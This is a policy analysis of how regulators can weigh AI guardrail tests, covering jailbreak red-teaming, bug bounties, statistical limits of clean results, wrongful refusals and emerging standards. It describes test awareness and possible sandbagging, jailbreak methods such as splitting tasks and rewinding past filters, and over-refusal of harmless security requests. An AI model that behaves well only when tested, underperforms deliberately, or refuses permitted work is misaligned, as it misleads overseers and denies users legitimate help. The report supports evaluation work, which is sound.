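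These percentages are hard to interpret because a fall could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less. GPT-5.6 Sol also often guessed wrongly, and in one Apollo assessment it completely misunderstood the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Hiding the setting is difficult too. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

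The AISI and Apollo tests of GPT-5.6 Sol concerned the model's own conduct, such as whether it would sabotage research or deceive its users. Test awareness is a serious problem for such tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass them all.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters less for guardrails against misuse. A separate input filter gives the same text the same score whether a tester or a criminal sends it, and a customer identity check does not depend on what the model believes. Trained refusals are more likely to be affected. A model might refuse more often when a request looks like a test, which would make the guardrail seem stronger than it is, or it might help more readily because it thinks the request is a harmless exercise, which would make the guardrail seem weaker. Testers can reduce both risks by using the public product and writing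 realistic requests. The published figures do not show either effect for harmful requests, so they add little to the case against guardrail tests.

Test awareness could still matter indirectly. If a model hid a dangerous skill during a capability evaluation, its provider might not realise that the model needed strong guardrails. AISI's 2025 report says models can deliberately underperform when told to, but its testers had not seen a model do so unprompted. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not fall.

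### What regulators could rely on instead

A regulator that distrusts guardrail tests would want a release to be acceptably safe even if the guardrails failed. One way to achieve this is to limit what the public model can do, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, though AISI says it is still unclear how precise and effective this is. Fable 5 instead passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. But a filter triggers the switch, so anyone who gets past the filter still reaches the stronger model.

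Another option is to restrict access. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic initially offers it only to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. This approach excludes many legitimate users, and developers need a way to vet users in advance. The US order against Fable 5 was meant to exclude only foreign nationals, but it cut off every customer because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign nationals.

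A regulator could also insist that the provider withhold the model. This gives the best protection against public misuse of that model, but it may not last. AISI notes that the cost of developing a given capability has historically fallen quickly, so other developers may soon reach it. Withholding the model also does not remove the dangers of internal use and testing, as the July 2026 incident at AISI showed.

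The remaining substitute is protection outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software before attackers can use AI to find the flaws. Giving defenders access to Mythos 5 before others serves this purpose. Such protection is attractive because it works even against models with no guardrails. But the AI Office supervises model providers and cannot make other organizations, such as hospitals, update their computers.

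These measures would make a regulator less dependent on guardrail tests, but most of them need tests of their own, as do the alternatives that providers might propose. The case for these measures is strongest when one failure could be catastrophic and there would be no time to repair the guardrails.

### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of testing say guardrails can be useful without being unbreakable. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours of expert work would deter some people, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI also argues that strong guardrails on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. OpenAI adds that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that works only once.

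Sceptics answer that a shared jailbreak spares other attackers the work of finding one, which is partly right. FAR.AI adapted public jailbreaks for its tests because it expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. The exact wording may therefore stop working while the underlying idea still works. Jailbreaks may also become easier to find. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

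Attackers can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one existed at all. The higher cost gives real protection only for tasks that Grok 4.5 cannot do.

The reply that weaknesses can be repaired is stronger when the provider runs the model on its own servers. Less than three weeks after the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which should stop old weaknesses from returning.

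But both percentages measure known attacks, so they have the same weakness as other fixed tests. Repairs can also make a product worse. The Decoder noted that Fable 5's new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often. Adding more filters helps against careless attackers, but Nasr and colleagues still got past several filters used together.

The best reply is that without tests, a regulator can only rely on the provider's claims. Almost all the sceptics' evidence comes from testing, including the discovery that two leading models were cheap to jailbreak. The AI Office can use even a single working jailbreak to challenge a provider's claims with some confidence, because it proves that a guardrail can fail. A test that finds no jailbreak shows only that those testers did not succeed, so it should carry weight only if they were capable and tried hard.

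## What a guardrail test result can show

How much weight a clean test deserves depends on how the testers ran it. Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires signatories to run their model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These terms come from experimental science and are harder to apply when the experiment is an attack by inventive people.

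### The three criteria

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the setting in which the testers ran it. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to show this, including using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test material out of the training data, and checking whether human graders agree.

Evaluators also have to ask whether the guardrail caused the result. If Harbour's model fails to write a working attack program, the filter may have stopped it, or the model may have been unable to write one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, describes a way to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic chose tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete, so a failure by Fable 5 suggested that the guardrails had stopped it.

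A filter may also do well because its developers trained it on the jailbreaks in the test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing Anthropic's filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work had never been used in training. But when they combined two filters, they chose the weights that worked best on the same test set. This makes the combination look better than it is, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

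A test result has external validity if it is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives an example of a test with weak external validity. Meta measured how often Llama 3 complied with harmful requests, but did not account for people removing its safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning the model. The score could have been accurate for the model as released but a poor guide to the risk.

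A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this by giving the AI Office its test data and code securely, or by having an independent party repeat the test. Repeating a test is easy with a fixed list of attacks but very hard with human attackers, because a tester who has found a jailbreak cannot search for it again as if for the first time, and the provider will usually have blocked it by then. A regulator could still replay the recorded attack if the provider kept the tested version. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility may not suit every evaluation, but say its absence needs careful justification.

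A test that does well on one criterion may do badly on another. Anyone can rerun a fixed list of 1,000 jailbreaks, but real attackers will not keep to the list. A month of attacks by inventive people is more realistic but can't be repeated exactly. A provider that wants to meet all three criteria will need more than one kind of test.

### Five kinds of evidence

A benchmark score measures how the guardrails perform on a fixed set of requests or attacks. In expert red-teaming, the provider has specialists attack the guardrails, while in a bug bounty it pays a wider group of people for the weaknesses they find. An external report gives the findings of an outside body such as AISI. Live monitoring records how the guardrails handle real traffic.

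| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Comparing versions on the same attacks, and checking that old weaknesses stay closed | Resistance to new attacks | The provider may have trained on similar attacks, or an average may hide one weak subject |
| Expert red-teaming | That a break is possible, and roughly how much skilled work it took | That no break exists | The testers may have had too little time, or more inside information than real attackers |
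| Bug bounty | Resistance to many people with varied ideas | Resistance to attackers with better tools than the rules allow | A large number of attempts may come from a few ideas, or the target may differ from the product |
| External report | A check on the provider's claims by someone with less to gain | The safety of versions released after the test | Short or restricted access can make the guardrails look stronger |
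| Live monitoring | How often the guardrails block real customers, and what misuse they catch | How much misuse nobody detected | A quiet log can mean few attacks or poor detection |

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These benchmark scores are good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better, but they do not mean that a criminal has an 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI presents the gain as an improvement in the model's own refusals, so the scores are little evidence of how well the filters around it work.

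Fixed and adaptive tests gave different results for Fable 5, as they had for GPT-5.6. When an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, according to Anthropic. AISI's testers, who could invent their own attacks, got it to answer single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours.

### What a clean result proves

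If Harbour's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound.

Attackers can try many more than 300 times, so they may well succeed even if the true success rate is below the 1% upper bound. If the true rate is 0.1%, Harbour's guardrails would probably pass the 300-attempt test, but the chance of at least one successful attack in 5,000 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%.

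Ruling this out would take a very large test. The success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.001% for the chance of any success in 5,000 attempts to stay below 5%. Harbour would need roughly 290,000 attempts without a success to show that with 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are not, and testers often try variations on one idea. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be ten. The upper bound would then be about 26%, not 1%.

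Attackers also learn from each refusal, and once they find a jailbreak they can keep using it. An attacker who fails 4,999 times and then finds a jailbreak that always works has a success rate of 0.02% so far, but will succeed on every later attempt until the provider blocks that jailbreak.

The upper bound is also based on treating the testers' attempts as a random sample of what attackers will do. Nobody can draw such a sample, because it would have to include techniques that haven't been invented yet. The calculation accounts for chance variation in the test results, but not for attackers finding better techniques than the testers did. A regulator would therefore learn more from the number of testers and distinct strategies than from the number of attempts.

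### What wrongful refusals cost

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of 100 million harmless requests, it blocks 500,000 of them. These blocks will not be spread evenly across users. Suppose security professionals send 2 million of the harmless requests and get 400,000 of the blocks. The filter then blocks one in five of their requests, even though the overall rate is 0.5%. A provider that reports only the overall rate hides how often its filter blocks people who are trying to defend computer networks.

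Providers can make a guardrail more robust by accepting more wrongful refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)*, Anthropic's first paper on this type of filter, testers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance to jailbreaks was weak evidence of what a usable product could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.38% for a later system from the same paper and 0.05% for their own. They measured the 0.05% rate on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores requests without affecting users. At that rate, the filter would refuse 50,000 of every 100 million requests, and some of those refusals would be correct.

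For Fable 5, Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a "safety margin", which is different from the margin in the Code's risk criteria. Wrongful refusals can therefore fall either because the provider built a more accurate filter or because it kept the same filter and narrowed the margin. The AI Office could tell which had happened only if it also saw how the new version performed under attack.

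A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In a test with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through its programming interface (API) and 0.49% on claude.ai. But when Fable 5's filters block a request, the product usually passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, so customers got at least one answer from the weaker model in up to 5% of sessions. Some of those switches will have been justified, and a weaker answer is better than none, but a regulator who saw only the 0.01% would not know about them.

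### How the set-up changes the figure

The number of successful attacks a guardrail test reports can depend on the threshold for success. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each question and scored the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. An attack that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak. For one version of the filters, the testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities and no universal jailbreak.

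The grader also has to consider the quality of the answers. Two attacks disguised both the request and the reply, and Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A grader that counted every unblocked reply as a success would overstate the danger from such attacks. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the quality of the answers less.

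Sometimes the dispute is about what the guardrail was supposed to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved finding and patching a weakness, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into individually permitted requests. Four of these ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model.

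A regulator could therefore count 11 breaks, four or none. Anthropic counts none under its own policy and expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. It could test this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something the guardrails were meant to withhold.

It can even be unclear whether an output came from the model in question. In June 2026, a researcher published an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and said the rest contained only general information from public sources.

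The grade can also depend on the date. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner now detects it.

A guardrail test result depends partly on the attempts allowed. Participants in Fable 5's public bug bounty found two jailbreaks, each for a single task, in about 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete about 5% of a set of cyber tasks. The attacker could send up to 400 messages in a run and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a filter blocked it, which the bounty participants could not do. The percentages also are not directly comparable because 0.002% is a share of attempts and 5% is a share of tasks.

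Neither figure is the true success rate. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that the automated attacker's tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage", so 5% could overstate how often the attacker would succeed at a serious operation. The bounty figure probably understates what a well-equipped attacker could do, because participants had no API access and so could not automate their attacks heavily.

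Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests use Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Only English and French are among the EU's 24 official languages, so a good score is weak evidence of how safely a model responds to requests in Polish or Greek. An average can also hide poor results in one language. A model that responded safely to 99% of requests in six languages and 80% in the seventh would score 96.3% overall if each language had equal weight.

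A guardrail test result describes only the exact version tested. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. The model is the same, but on claude.ai it also receives standing instructions from Anthropic, known as a system prompt. Without these instructions, it failed about 11 times as often. Both tests left out additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in the real product, so neither figure describes what customers encounter.

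The same model's score can also change between reports. Fable 5 scored 98.51% on claude.ai in the June system card and 99.54% in the September one, so its failure rate fell by more than two-thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. But the score through the API was 96.94% both times, so it is hard to tell whether the test or the product changed.

Guardrails can differ between customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI's systems flag a tester's account after hundreds of suspicious requests, the tester may face stronger guardrails than a criminal with a new account.

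The Code addresses part of this problem. Its glossary defines "model" as generally covering all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no guardrails, and those in wide use. A signatory therefore cannot rely only on a test of its best-protected version.

### Three published results

**Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests.** For their final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The researchers compare this with three earlier versions:

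| Version of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The internal validity is fairly good. The researchers explain how they graded answers and report a refusal rate for each version, so readers can see that they did not gain robustness by blocking far more traffic. But the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be the strongest, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to show it. The versions also guarded different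 models, and the prizes and questions changed during the project.

External validity is the larger problem. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the version with two filters in sequence, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found some using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty was therefore a poor measure of what the most capable attackers could do to that version, and the same may be true of the final system. Another laboratory could repeat the general design but could reproduce the particular human attacks only by replaying them.

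Most of the attempts in Anthropic's June 2026 Fable 5 bounty were made against a different model, Opus 4.8. The public competition used that model with the same main filter as Fable 5 and a similar probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. If those submissions were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.15%. This is much weaker evidence than the 100,000 public attempts appear to provide.

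Using tasks that older models could complete supports the result's internal validity. The substitute model and the limits on participants weaken its external validity, and Anthropic disclosed these limitations. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days of the launch was narrow, so it does not contradict the finding of no universal jailbreak. But it shows that a large bounty with almost no successes can miss a weakness that other people find quickly. To reproduce the result, the AI Office would need both sets of filters as they were in June, and Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's.

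Anthropic revised its automated attack test for its September 2026 system card. It removed two tasks, added seven, replaced one grader with a newer model and standardised on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on Fable 5 and two other models, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

This is the best of the three results for comparing versions, because each model was tested on the same tasks and the repeated runs show how much the scores vary by chance. It is also the easiest to reproduce, since software can repeat an attack procedure more consistently than people can. Because of the revision, the September scores are not comparable with the 5% from June.

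The test is a weaker guide to real attacks because it uses one automated attacker limited to 400 calls to the model. Anthropic partly made up for this with outside testers such as Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. That check was useful but short, given that the vulnerability in the final system for weapons-related requests took 30 hours to find.

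### The minimum a result should state

The Code requires signatories to report their results, tasks and scoring methods, but it has no separate checklist for guardrail tests. The following minimum is an inference from the three criteria and the cases above, not a legal requirement. Before a regulator relies on a guardrail test, the result should state:

- the claim it is meant to support, including which misuse the guardrails must prevent and by whom;
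- the exact version tested, with its filters, system prompt and type of account, and every known difference from the product on sale;
- the date of the test and any changes to the guardrails since then;
- how many testers took part, their skills, the hours they spent, and what access and inside information they had;
- whether they could adapt their attacks, how many tries they had, whether they could rewind, and how many distinct strategies they used;
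- which subjects and languages the requests covered, with separate results for each;
- who graded the answers and by what standard, and which reported breaks the provider reclassified;
- the number of successes and attempts, with a range of uncertainty and the assumptions behind it;
- how many harmless requests the same version blocked or passed to a weaker model, under the same settings;
- which parts of the test the regulator can rerun, and with what materials.

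Signatories should already have most of this information, because Measure 10.1 of the Code requires them to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and guardrails for at least ten years after release, and to give these to the AI Office on request. If a provider cannot say which version it tested or how it graded the answers, the AI Office has good reason to disregard the result, however many attempts the testers made.

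## Whether standards can fix a method and a pass mark

A technical standard could require every provider to run and report its guardrail tests in the same way, and could also set the result needed to pass. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act seems to call for at least common methods, because it requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because a protocol becomes standard when many organisations agree on it and keep using it, while attackers can change the state of the art within months.

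The Act does not specify whose protocols count. It can hardly mean only formal European standards, since none exists for general-purpose models and the duty has applied since August 2025. A looser reading would include testing software that many organisations share. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists several examples, such as Inspect AI, a framework from the UK's AISI that includes benchmarks for safeguards, and LM Eval Harness, which runs any language model on the same inputs and code. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the attacks and decide how many may succeed.

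### What a harmonised standard would change

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to a European standards body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI). CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and wider society. When the committee has finished a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Providers that follow the standard are then presumed to comply.

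According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof from the provider to public authorities. Suppose a harmonised standard required ten expert testers to spend 200 hours attacking a model's guardrails, and Harbour, the invented provider with a dangerous cyber model, did so. The AI Office would then have to show that Harbour's testing was inadequate, for instance because the testers had ignored a dangerous subject.

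Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". A standard that set a test method but no pass mark would help Harbour show that it had met its duty to evaluate the model under Article 55(1)(a), but not that it had reduced the risk enough under Article 55(1)(b). To cover that second duty, the standard would also have to address how well guardrails must work.

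Article 55(2) also allows providers to rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", so lawmakers apparently saw codes as a stopgap. If the first standard covered only testing methods, providers would still need guidance on everything else, and the text does not specify whether they could keep using the Code for the parts the standard left out. Denying them that would make little sense, but a court might have to settle the point.

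### What the European standards cover now

Article 40 of the Act provides for standards for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and requires the Commission to request them without undue delay (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission has held back on general-purpose models. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, it first wants to see how the Code works in practice, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

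That date is plausible, given how long the standards for high-risk systems have taken. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first standard would appear in June 2030.

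The October 2026 standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures and responsibilities that a provider of high-risk systems must have. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard isn't a test of guardrails, though it may help a company organise its testing.

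The Commission's request covers ten areas, all for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The last two are the closest to guardrail testing. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the cybersecurity and risk-management standards as still in development. None of the major JTC 21 projects on the sheet has general-purpose models in its title. When the cybersecurity standard is ready, AI model providers may be able to use methods from it, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity under Article 55.

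JTC 21 has had little capacity for new work. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. A few weeks earlier, their technical board had put new AI projects outside the Commission's request on hold, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee is therefore unlikely to start a standard for general-purpose models on its own initiative.

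The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission describes its officials as observers who do not draft the standards. But *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) found that the EU had intervened in exceptional ways, actively participating in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

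These concerns would be more serious if a committee had to set a pass mark for guardrails. Engineers can measure how often attacks succeed, but accepting a 1% success rate means deciding how much risk the public should bear. Technical experts have no special authority to decide that. If officials steered the committee towards a figure, outsiders would have good reason to ask how they had chosen it.

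### Benchmarks as a trigger for stricter duties

A study by Vanschoren for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes that regulators also use a pass mark to help decide which models need the strictest supervision. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and it covers how to identify models with systemic risk, not how to approve their guardrails.

Models are currently placed in the systemic-risk class mainly on the basis of their general capabilities. Vanschoren suggests adding a second trigger, based on safety benchmarks that measure how readily a model produces harmful output. A model with modest general abilities might still be good at helping with cyberattacks, and a test of general knowledge could miss this. A very capable model is also not necessarily very dangerous.

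Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren would divide them into two tiers:

- In the first tier, every general-purpose model would take a set of cheap capability tests, along with efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- In the second tier, models that scored above a threshold would take targeted safety tests, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons. So would models meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnostics, whatever their scores.

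The tiers save money, but they partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. Suppose a small model has mediocre general abilities and no special purpose, but is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It would fall below the capability threshold and show no warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, so it would generally not be given the cyber test that could have revealed this ability. Adding one cheap test for each major risk to the first tier would reduce this problem.

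A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because of refusals that anyone can train away. The regulator would therefore need a second result, with the refusals removed, to classify an open-weight model such as the one from the invented company Commons.

Vanschoren finds that existing benchmarks are not ready for much regulatory use. One survey counted 144 safety evaluations, but many cover very narrow subjects, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Benchmarks for cybersecurity are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Much of the older research was about biased or offensive content, whereas the Code mainly covers misuse and security. Companies have their own safety frameworks but lack common standards.

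Better benchmarks would still go out of date. Vanschoren recommends that expert groups review them continuously and that enforcement authorities update them about every six months. At that rate, they would change about seven times in the 41 months Europe took to produce its first harmonised AI standard. Vanschoren also recommends that the rules allow better kinds of test to replace the benchmarks, and that human red-teamers look for weaknesses that fixed questions miss.

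### International standards and benchmarks

International bodies are slightly further along than JTC 21 on testing methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI that is developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on AI testing. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a new part, 42119-8, to standardise how organisations test generative AI systems. The proposal builds on Singapore's testing tools, including a starter kit for checking the safety and reliability of applications based on language models, according to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). As of July, the series was still in development.

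A finished ISO/IEC standard would not automatically be accepted in the EU as a basis for complying with the Act. European bodies can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers to build on them where it can. But it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, because that standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's quality-management duties, so it asked for EN 18286. A testing standard could have the same problem if, for example, it was designed to make applications reliable for customers and did little to address customers who want to misuse them.

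The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on process. In the second draft of its voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk from foundation models, published in January 2025, it advises developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk, add safeguards and check that the risk is under control before release. This resembles the Code's approach. The draft does not specify a common set of attacks or an acceptable success rate for them.

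*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, introduces version 0.5 of its Jailbreak Benchmark, which tests guardrails under attack. Testers first give a model harmful requests in plain form and record how often it responds safely, then repeat the test using jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the drop in performance the "Resilience Gap". Both rounds use the same grading rules, so a change in the score should reflect the attacks and not stricter grading. The benchmark has versions for text alone and for text combined with images.

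All 39 models tested in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* did worse under attack than in the plain test. This is good evidence that ordinary safety scores overstate how well guardrails resist misuse. Readers can learn little about any one company from the results, because MLCommons withheld the models' names. MLCommons still labelled the benchmark a draft release in mid-2026.

The Resilience Gap alone could mislead a regulator. Suppose one model responds safely to 99% of plain requests and 85% of requests with a jailbreak, while another scores 80% and 75%. The first model's gap is 14 percentage points and the second's is 5. A pass mark based on the gap would favour the second model, even though it responds unsafely more often both with and without a jailbreak. The score under attack is a better basis for a pass mark, and the gap can supplement it.

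The benchmark uses widely known jailbreaks. This makes the test easy to repeat, and a model that fails it has a weakness that ordinary attackers can find. But developers can also prepare for those particular jailbreaks.

Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. Other developers already defend against all of these attacks in deployed products, so a provider whose model fails cannot easily argue that nobody knew how to do better. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, failing shows that people can break a model with techniques that rivals have learned to stop, but passing does not certify that the model is secure.

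A minimum based on other companies' defences will rise only when those defences improve. If every provider neglected an attack, the Minimal Standard would not include it. Since the Code expects testing beyond accepted best practice, a signatory that only met the Minimal Standard would probably fall short of its commitments.

| Text | Status | Tests guardrails under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | In development as of July 2026 | Not yet; it is to describe how to test AI |
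| NIST guidance on misuse risk | Second draft published in January 2025 | No; it describes a process for developers |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | Version 0.5, draft release | Yes, with widely known jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards | Version 1.0, July 2026 | Yes, with combinations of known techniques |

### China's refusal test

China has gone further than the EU by putting numbers in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It is mainly for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the registration of such services with the authorities. Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek, neither of which has signed the EU's Code, helped draft it.

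CSET's English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains three thresholds for model output:

| Test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
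| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the 90% threshold is in the main requirements. The two refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods, so they have less force than they might seem to. CSET's introduction to the translation also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies are competing so hard to release new models.

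The two refusal thresholds are well designed because a model cannot pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer deliberately cover sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and health, so the test can detect a model that refuses whenever a sensitive word appears. The Code has no equivalent limit on wrongful refusals.

The refusal test measures something rather different from misuse in the EU sense. The 17 risks fall into two groups. One is content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other is discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is not a separate category, although some of it could fall under headings such as endangering national security. A model could therefore score very well on this test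 and still have very weak guardrails against the risks that matter most under the Code.

The test also relies on fairly direct questions. The standard requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, whereas a jailbreak usually disguises a harmful request. A separate clause requires providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks. Although the standard is unusually numerical, assessors check compliance with this clause by reviewing the provider's monitoring systems, detection measures and logs, and do not measure how often attacks succeed.

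An average over many subjects can hide a complete failure in one of them. Suppose a question bank has 500 questions, of which 20 are about promoting terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses the other 480. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the 20, so the model would refuse about 96% of the sample and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 12 questions are too few to measure a refusal rate very precisely, so the question bank would have to be larger.

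A 95% threshold would also be far too low for a model such as Harbour's. If a model has a one in 20 chance of answering each harmful request, independent of the others, someone who sends 14 has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, which each do limited damage, but not for instructions that could disable a company's network.

The standard requires question banks to be updated at least once a month, which is much faster than any European procedure. But it specifies only a bank's size and coverage, so two assessors can write questions of very different difficulty. It also leaves room for training to the test, because it suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest them. That is sensible engineering, but if a company used the same bank for its formal assessment, the score would mostly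 show how well the model had learned those questions.

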